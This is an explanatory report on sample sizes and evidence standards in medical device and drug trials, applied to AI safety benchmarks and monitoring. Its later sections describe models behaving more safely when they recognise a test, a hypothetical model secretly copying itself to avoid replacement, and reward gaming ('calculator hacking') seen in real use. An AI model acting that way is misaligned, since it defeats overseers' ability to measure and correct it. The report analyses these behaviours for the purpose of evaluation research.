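Researchers who validate prediction models have often used a rule of thumb for sample size, such as 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who don't. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object that no fixed number suits every model and setting. They simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. The simulation assumed that the model's predicted risks were correct. Even so, among patients with a predicted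 risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30% across the studies.

Riley and colleagues propose instead choosing an acceptable interval width for each measure, calculating the sample size each one needs, and using the largest. They applied this to a model that predicts back pain from brain scans and other signals, which its developers had tested on 53 people. The four measures required between 184 and 886 people, so a new study would need 886. Because the calculation relies on a guess about how well the model performs, they repeated it with a more pessimistic guess, which raised the number to 905. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends these formulas and relates the size of a study to the expected gain in the model's clinical usefulness.

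AI regulators could borrow this procedure, but they would need to change its defaults. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. That is good precision for a sensitivity of 85%, but for a harm rate of 1%, the upper bound could be 6% or more.

### The trial of IDx-DR

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It reports whether the patient has more than a mild form and should see a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's *pivotal trial*, the main study supporting its application.

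The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system to analyze after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took more detailed pictures with a different camera. Three expert readers graded the photographer's pictures without knowing the system's results, and their majority grade was the reference standard.

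The investigators set two numbers for each measure: a floor that the system had to beat, and the performance they expected.

| | Floor | Expected | Participants planned | Participants analysed | Correct verdicts | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 149 with the disease | 198 | 173 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 682 without it | 621 | 556 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

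The results come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw proportions. The planned numbers follow from two error rates. A system exactly at the floor was to have a 2.5% chance of passing, and one at the expected level at least an 85% chance. If p₀ is the floor and p₁ the expected value, the number needed is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.036 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

which gives 149 for sensitivity. (The 682 corresponds to 90% power.)

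Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its sensitivity goal of 85% because its observed sensitivity was 87.2%. But the lower end of the confidence interval is 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above the 75% floor but did not show that it was above 85%. If the true sensitivity were 87.2%, showing that it was above 85% would take about 2,000 people with the disease, ten times as many as the trial had. A regulator who sets a limit for a chatbot should therefore say whether the confidence bound must meet the limit or only the observed rate must.

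The same plan works for a harm rate. Suppose the limit is 3% and the developer expects a rate of 1%. With the error rates planned for the IDx-DR trial, the test needs 432 independent scenarios and allows up to six failures.

IDx-DR also had to meet its sensitivity and specificity goals at once. A system that referred every patient would have 100% sensitivity but be useless, and it would fail the specificity goal. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so a safety test also needs a limit on needless refusals.

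IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, so the precautions against bias matter. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial. The contractor also kept the results from the company until the data were final, and nobody analysed the results early.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no reference grade and 33 had photographs the system rejected for poor quality. This left 819 for the main analysis. The investigators also calculated sensitivity assuming the system had been wrong about all 40 people without a grade. It fell to 80.7%, but the lower bound of 76.7% was still above the floor. AI testers could do the same calculation for responses that a judge fails to score. Ten of the 33 people with rejected photographs had the disease, but the product's instructions are for clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

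Too few of the early participants had retinopathy, so the investigators began recruiting people with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have it. This can distort specificity, because participants without retinopathy who are recruited this way may be harder to classify than typical ones. A correction the investigators had planned for this raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%.

Even so, the trial provides relatively little evidence about the most serious cases. The system caught 37 of the 38 participants whose sight was in danger. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in this group runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, so it could be missing almost one such patient in seven.

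An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images, so the share of missed cases rose from 3% to about 13% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase: the trial's reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's pictures, novices had taken the system's pictures, and the patients were less strictly selected than those in a laboratory collection.

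### Goals and repeat tests for later devices

AEYE-DS, a newer system for the same disease, had higher goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the system's first trial. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA decisions, lists the lower confidence bounds as 83.3% and 88.2%, so the system met both goals.

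It did so narrowly. The published percentages correspond to 53 correct verdicts on 57 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 93%. With so few patients, one more miss would have lowered the bound to 81.1%, below the goal of 82%, and the system would have failed.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set rules for later devices of the same type. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces these rules. Companies must give a confidence interval for every measure of performance. They can't treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. They must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera.

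IDx ran repeat tests in a separate study of 24 people, with 240 sets of images, and found 99.6% agreement. For AEYE-DS, agreement between operators was 98% with a desktop camera and 95% with a handheld one. These repeat tests correspond to repeated runs of a chatbot. They measure consistency, and the companies did not count the repeated images as additional patients in the main trial.

### How experts settle the right answer

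In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists examining patients in person caught an average of 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, depending on the study. A single specialist's opinion would therefore have been a poor reference standard for IDx-DR, which is why device studies use panels.

Studies combine a panel's opinions in several ways. In the IDx-DR and AEYE-DS trials, three readers graded separately and the majority decided. Others use two readers and call in a third when they disagree, or have the readers discuss each case until they agree. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it also lets a senior reader sway the others. For some diseases, investigators can wait for a biopsy or follow patients for a year or two instead of relying on a panel.

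A panel can also agree and be wrong if none of its members can see the relevant evidence. In the IDx-DR trial, scans that measure the thickness of the retina showed swelling at its centre in 19 participants. The expert readers had identified only six of these participants from the photographs. Adding the scans to the reference standard lowered the system's sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. Similarly, clinicians who score a chatbot's reply can read the conversation but don't know the user's medical history or what the user did next.

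Many AI devices advise a doctor instead of replacing one. To test these, companies often run a *multi-reader, multi-case study*, in which a group of doctors all read the same cases with and without the AI, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. The result should apply to other doctors as well as other patients, so the analysis treats both as samples. If R doctors read C cases, the variance of the average improvement is

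V_readers/R + V_cases/C + V_rest/(R × C).

Here V_readers is the variation between doctors in how much the AI helps them, V_cases is the variation between cases, and V_rest is the remaining variation.

Suppose the AI raises doctors' accuracy by 4 points on average, but the gain varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 6 points. With five doctors, this variation alone produces a standard error of 2.7 points, so the study couldn't reliably detect the gain however many cases the doctors read. With 20 doctors, the standard error from this variation falls to 1.3 points. Safety tests that rely on three or four clinicians have the same weakness as the five-doctor study.

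### What drug trials add

A diagnostic study can check each verdict against the patient's true condition, but a drug trial can't check the drug's effect on each patient, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. Investigators therefore compare the treated patients with a *control group*, which receives a placebo, another treatment or no treatment. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) says the comparison has to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

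*Randomisation* makes the comparison fair. If chance decides who gets the drug, the groups will differ only by chance at the start, even in ways nobody has measured. *Blinding* means that patients and doctors don't know who received what, which keeps their expectations from affecting the results.

A harm rate has no control group, so finding that 1% of a chatbot's medical answers are dangerous doesn't show whether its users are better or worse off than people who use a search engine or ask a friend. A harmful response is also what drug regulators call a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is supposed to predict how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA prefers trials to measure those outcomes directly where feasible.

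Some drug trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The FDA warns that such a result could mean either that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did. AILuminate's relative grades are ambiguous in the same way, because a system that matches the reference models may be as unsafe as they are.

The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, adopted the main statistical guideline for drug trials, ICH E9, in 1998. Under E9, investigators choose one main outcome, the analysis and the number of patients before they see any results. By convention, they accept a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring the drug better than the control and a 10% to 20% risk of missing a real effect of the size they planned for.

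Fixing the main outcome in advance matters because a trial with many outcomes has many chances of a lucky result. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe versions of a chatbot in 12 independent hazard categories, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement. The chance of at least one false improvement is 46%. Naming one category in advance as the main outcome would have kept the risk at 5%.

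### What 1,500 patients can reveal

Another guideline, ICH E1 of 1994, covers the safety of drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends giving a new drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and at least 100 who take it for a year.

If none of the 1,500 people suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper confidence bound on its true rate at 0.2%. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case among the 1,500 at various true rates.

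| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one case among 1,500 people | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 100 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because one case is convincing only if the harm hardly ever happens without the drug. Suppose 1% of similar patients have a heart attack each year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With the conventional 2.5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, a trial would need about 7,750 patients in each group to detect the increase. For harms that appear only after a year of use, the relevant sample is closer to 100 people, and if none of them has the harm, the upper bound on its rate is 3%.

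Drug regulators therefore approve medicines without knowing their rarer side effects. They accept this because the patients may benefit, and because doctors and companies keep reporting side effects after approval. The figure of 1,500 patients is a compromise for one class of drugs, not a general standard of safety. AILuminate already has eight times as many prompts, but the 1,500 are real patients whose doctors can see what happens to them.

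### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, two of its leaders at the time announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally require one good trial plus confirmatory evidence. That evidence could include laboratory findings about how the drug works or results from related drugs.

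Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one study, and such approvals had already become common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

The FDA issued its draft guidance in June 2026, after the announcement. The draft is not binding, and it keeps two or more trials as another way to qualify. Public comments closed on 22 September, according to the trade column *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (Clinical Supply Leader, 3 December). The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001 when their results are exceptionally compelling, but in September its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

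The statistical case for two trials is that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one but only about a 0.06% chance of succeeding in both. Prasad and Makary reply that companies no longer test substances they know nothing about, and that two badly designed trials can both mislead. They also estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

The arguments for accepting a single drug trial are weaker for AI benchmarks. Biologists can often explain why a drug should work, but developers know much less about why a chatbot refuses one request and answers another. A second benchmark also costs far less than a second trial, and if a different team writes it, it guards against design flaws in the first benchmark as well as chance results. A regulator could therefore reasonably require two independent tests of AI even if drug regulators accept one trial.

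### A randomised test of AI in breast screening

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening took place in Sweden, and Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

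Screening with AI caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the group screened without AI. It raised no more false alarms, and interim results had shown that it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, matters more to patients. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a reduction of 12%. This difference could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial with the conventional 2.5% risk of a false success would need about 580,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

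Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. The trial is strong evidence that AI can find more cancers with less work, but it doesn't yet show that women live longer as a result.

### What most cleared devices have shown

Trials on this scale are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025.

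| Evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that investigators planned them before collecting the data, but they classify four as retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and nine of the trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

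The review probably misses some trials because it relied on registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries. It could overlook a trial that began after clearance or one the company didn't mention. It also doesn't show that the other 1,323 devices went untested. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Companies often do this by running the software on stored images.

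*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviews 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 46.7% had a published sample size, and the median was 300. Six devices had a randomised trial. If 10% of the people in a study of 300 had the disease, the study could estimate a sensitivity of 85% only to within about 13 percentage points. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

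An AI developer asked to meet "the medical standard" could fairly reply that most medical AI doesn't meet it either. The IDx-DR trial is a better model for regulators than the testing of the average device, because the FDA had no earlier product to compare IDx-DR with and needed direct evidence.

### Medical studies and AI benchmarks compared

The table compares good medical practice with typical safety benchmarks. The two percentages come from Bean and colleagues' review of language-model benchmarks of all kinds.

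| | Diagnostic device study | Drug trial | AI safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of observation | One patient | One patient | One response |
| Sampling | Patients from clinics like those that will use the device | Volunteers who meet set criteria, with random assignment to treatment | Scenarios that designers write or collect; 17% of benchmarks use any random sampling |
| Reference standard | Blinded expert panel, biopsy or follow-up | Patients' health, or a surrogate for it | Verdict of raters or an AI judge under a written rule |
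| Prespecification | Goal, analysis and software version | Main outcome, analysis and number of patients | Usually the scoring rule, but seldom a limit that a confidence bound must clear |
| Independence | One result per patient, with repeat tests analysed separately | Usually one main result per patient | Often many variants of one template, counted as separate scenarios |
| Error control | For IDx-DR, a 2.5% risk of passing a system at the floor and at least 85% power | Usually a 2.5% risk of a false success and 80% to 90% power | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of benchmarks |
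| Changes after approval | An agreed protocol for deciding which changes need a new submission | New evidence for a new dose or use, sometimes based on the approved drug | No general rule; the developer can update the model at any time |

Device makers don't always need to test a device on new patients after changing it. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR in 2022 based on images from the original trial, on which the new version had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. The equivalent for a chatbot is rerunning a benchmark after each update. This is a fair test only if the developer hasn't used the stored cases to improve the system, which is a good reason to have an outside body keep them.

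### Where the analogy fails

Regulators have less reason to accept small samples from AI developers than from drug companies, because scenarios are cheap to write and hurt nobody, while patients are expensive to recruit and may be harmed by a trial. Testers can also create rare situations. To estimate how often a chatbot recognises a suicidal user, they can write 196 scenarios about suicidal users without searching through 1,960 people to find real ones. But unlike trial patients, whose diseases are real, these users are invented, so the scenarios may leave out what makes real cases difficult.

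Medical devices also have much narrower inputs and outputs than chatbots, which accept anything a user can type. IDx-DR takes four photographs from one model of camera and gives one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. The FDA's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that generative systems may receive combinations of information that never came up during development. This makes it hard to define the limits of a product's intended use.

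Without a clear intended use, testers have no defined population of inputs to sample from, so a confidence interval has no clear meaning. A regulator can partly solve this by approving a chatbot for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions about one company's medicines, and requiring the developer to block other topics. The approval could still become outdated if the product relies on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may change the model often.

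Some users deliberately try to cause harm, and medical statistics has no good equivalent. Patients don't try to fool a retinal camera, but an attacker who gets a refusal will rephrase the request and share whatever works. The harm rate from these attacks depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so regulators can't estimate it from a random sample of ordinary users. For dangerous requests, regulators would need a separate test, such as the expert attack campaigns that Kaur proposes, with a fixed budget for the attackers and its own limit on how often they may succeed.

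## Whether benchmark results predict what happens in use

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The drugs' effect on irregular heartbeats, the surrogate endpoint, had not predicted their effect on deaths.

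A benchmark score is a surrogate for the harm that a regulator wants to prevent. Kaur borrows medicine's condition that a surrogate must predict the real outcome in the population concerned before anyone relies on it. Establishing that a benchmark does this requires comparing its scores with outcomes, and making the benchmark larger is no substitute.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

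Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations in which the user omits an important symptom, and never otherwise. A benchmark that always describes the symptoms in full would find no failures in 3,000 scenarios, which gives an upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If half of real users omit an important symptom, the failure rate in use is 5%, or 50 times the bound. Another 300,000 scenarios of the same kind would lower the bound further without detecting any of these failures.

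Kaur points out that a clean test result puts no bound on the harm rate in use unless the tester assumes some link between the test and real use. For example, the tester might assume that the system behaves the same way in both, and that no kind of situation is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test. If the test gives a bound of 0.1% and w is 10, a regulator could claim a bound of 1% in use. If the test leaves out a kind of situation that occurs in use, w is infinite and there is no bound.

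Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, which is what their designers intended.

### What people do with a knowledgeable chatbot

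Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared test scores with real people's results. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical situations and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the UK public to imagine themselves in these situations, and randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

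| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI-simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

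Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. Users left details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. Users then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, chatbots correctly sent one for emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

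Ordinary testing would have missed how poorly people sometimes did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, were little better as predictors. If they had predicted people's results perfectly, a situation that was ten points easier for the simulated patients would also have been ten points easier for people. Instead, it was only two to three points easier for judging the level of care, and the figure for naming conditions was about zero or slightly negative. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten situations per model, but even the upper ends of the confidence intervals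 are no higher than about six points. Benchmarks such as VERA-MH, in which AI models play suicidal users, therefore need to be checked against real users.

The study is limited because its models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and because its participants were only imagining their symptoms. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and lose less information. Only another study with real users could show whether it does, since neither exam questions nor simulated patients revealed the problem the first time.

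### From written cases to patients in Kenya

Three studies from Kenya measure the value of medical AI, one with a benchmark and two in clinics. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in the clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network.

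| | Benchmark | Clinic study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 507 written cases | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Comparison | Answers from five models and from doctors | Clinicians with and without an AI assistant | Clinicians with and without an AI assistant |
| Judges | Six family physicians | 108 physicians, who read the notes of 5,666 visits | Six family physicians, who reviewed follow-up data |
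| Main result | For limiting the severity of possible harm, models scored 4.29 to 4.68 out of 5 and doctors 3.16 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without |

The judges in all three studies weren't told which answers or visits involved AI, but in the benchmark they could probably guess. The doctors wrote by hand, with a median of 100 words, while the models' median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. The instructions also differed, with the doctors asked to advise a nurse and the models asked to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Longer answers leave out less, which may explain part of the models' lead. Agreement between the physicians ranged from worse than chance to moderate (weighted kappas of −0.10 to 0.55). Mwaniki and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence of better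 care in practice.

AI Consult, the assistant in the clinics, used GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The fall in errors is encouraging, but the judges relied on notes, and the assistant prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The measured fall in treatment errors was 13% when physicians judged the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did, possibly because an AI judge gives better ratings to notes that an AI helped to shape. Agreement among the physicians was also low, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

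Korom and colleagues also called patients eight days later to ask how they felt, but reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% were not feeling better with AI, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

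The later trial counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Neither figure establishes an effect. With AI, the odds that a clinician's note contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high. As in the Swedish mammography trial, there was a clear change in the intermediate measure but not in the outcome.

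This is weak evidence that AI Consult doesn't help patients, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 13% relative drop, similar to the drop in treatment errors in the earlier study, would take about 64,000 patients in each group, allowing for clustering by clinician as the trial did. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients. Regulators can't ask for a trial of that size before every release, so they need surrogates. But they could ask for a few such trials and use them to find out which cheaper measures they can trust.

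### A benchmark that may overstate danger

Benchmark scores can also overstate risk. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

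The result is far from what the benchmark scores might suggest, but it doesn't rule out a real danger. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A regulator could reasonably treat a high score on such a benchmark as a reason to run a larger trial, but not as a measurement of the danger.

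### Forecasts checked against real use

Few developers publish a prediction of how often a model will misbehave and then check it. OpenAI's researchers did so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. They then used an AI judge to check these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

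For comparison, they used a conventional safety test of prompts that had caused failures before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. A set of difficult prompts can help find failures but still poorly predict whether they are becoming more common.

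The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, mainly because many of them barely changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task's reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Engineers may be able to fix these differences.

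A regulator could use this method of checking predictions even without access to a company's logs, since forecasts based on public collections of conversations were weaker but still useful. But the method predicts how often a judge will flag responses, which is itself a surrogate for harm. The study also left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

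### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons become harder if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*, and they measure it separately from the tendency to change behavior because of it.

It is well established that AI models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest in that family. A 2025 study of nine models, which Li and colleagues built on, had found scores of up to 83%. They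 also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

Evidence that models act on this ability is more mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on the setting it infers. A gap of one percentage point would equal the entire permitted harm rate in a test with a 1% limit.

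Suppose an unsafe model recognises a fraction a of the scenarios as tests and behaves safely on those. If its harm rate in use is h, its harm rate in the test is (1 − a)h. A judge that missed a fraction a of the harmful responses would have the same effect. If a is 80%, a clean result on 299 scenarios gives an upper bound on h of 5% instead of 1%, and the regulator would need 1,497 clean scenarios to bring the bound back to 1%.

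Adding scenarios doesn't help if the model recognises the test as a whole and behaves safely throughout. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would do this. It would then produce a clean result at least one time in five, so a clean result can't cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of five, even with a million scenarios. Kaur makes a similar but more general point that if one strategy governs all the model's answers, those answers can't provide more information than knowing the strategy would.

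Testers can look for signs that a model recognises a benchmark as a test by comparing how often it mentions being tested in the benchmark and in real use. The developers of the model Beam did this and found similar rates, except in their test of attacks on its safeguards. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested.

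OpenAI brought the rate close to that of real use by starting from real conversations. This is harder to do for the most serious dangers. The UK AI Security Institute notes in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of them arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so the task alone may show a model that it is being tested.

### Describing an action and taking it

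Many benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a regulator can learn little from the answers about an agent built on the same model. One of their examples is SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that had the tightest bound among the eight suites Kaur audited.

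A questionnaire might describe a model at work inside an AI company, state that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, mention that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent in that position would receive a stream of lunch plans, emails and documents, with the news of its replacement somewhere among them. It would have to notice the news, work out what it could do and carry out a series of steps, with each result affecting the next. The agent has different inputs, many more possible actions and continuing contact with its environment, and the software around it also changes how the model processes information. Relying on a questionnaire also means assuming that a model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately.

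Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Gringras's experiments partly support their argument, since changing only the software around a model moved some safety scores by more than 15 points. Questionnaires may still work as a quick first screen, because a model that openly chooses the harmful option deserves a closer look. Choosing the safe option is much weaker evidence. Researchers could find out how weak by giving the same models the same situations, first as questions and then as tasks with working tools.

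### What monitoring can detect

After release, developers can observe real use instead of guessing what users will ask, but they still need many observations to detect rare harms. The figures in the table apply when reviewers check a random sample of conversations and recognise every harm. The last column is for an 80% chance of detecting that a known harm rate has doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

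| Harm rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case | Conversations to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 910 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 91,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 9.1 million |

The 0.003% row is roughly the lowest rate at which Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

A popular chatbot has more than enough conversations to detect rare harms, but people can't read them all. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. Reviewers who read 1,000 a day would need 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing a single harmful conversation, and by then about 3,000 would have occurred. An AI judge could read everything, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day while catching at most ten real harms.

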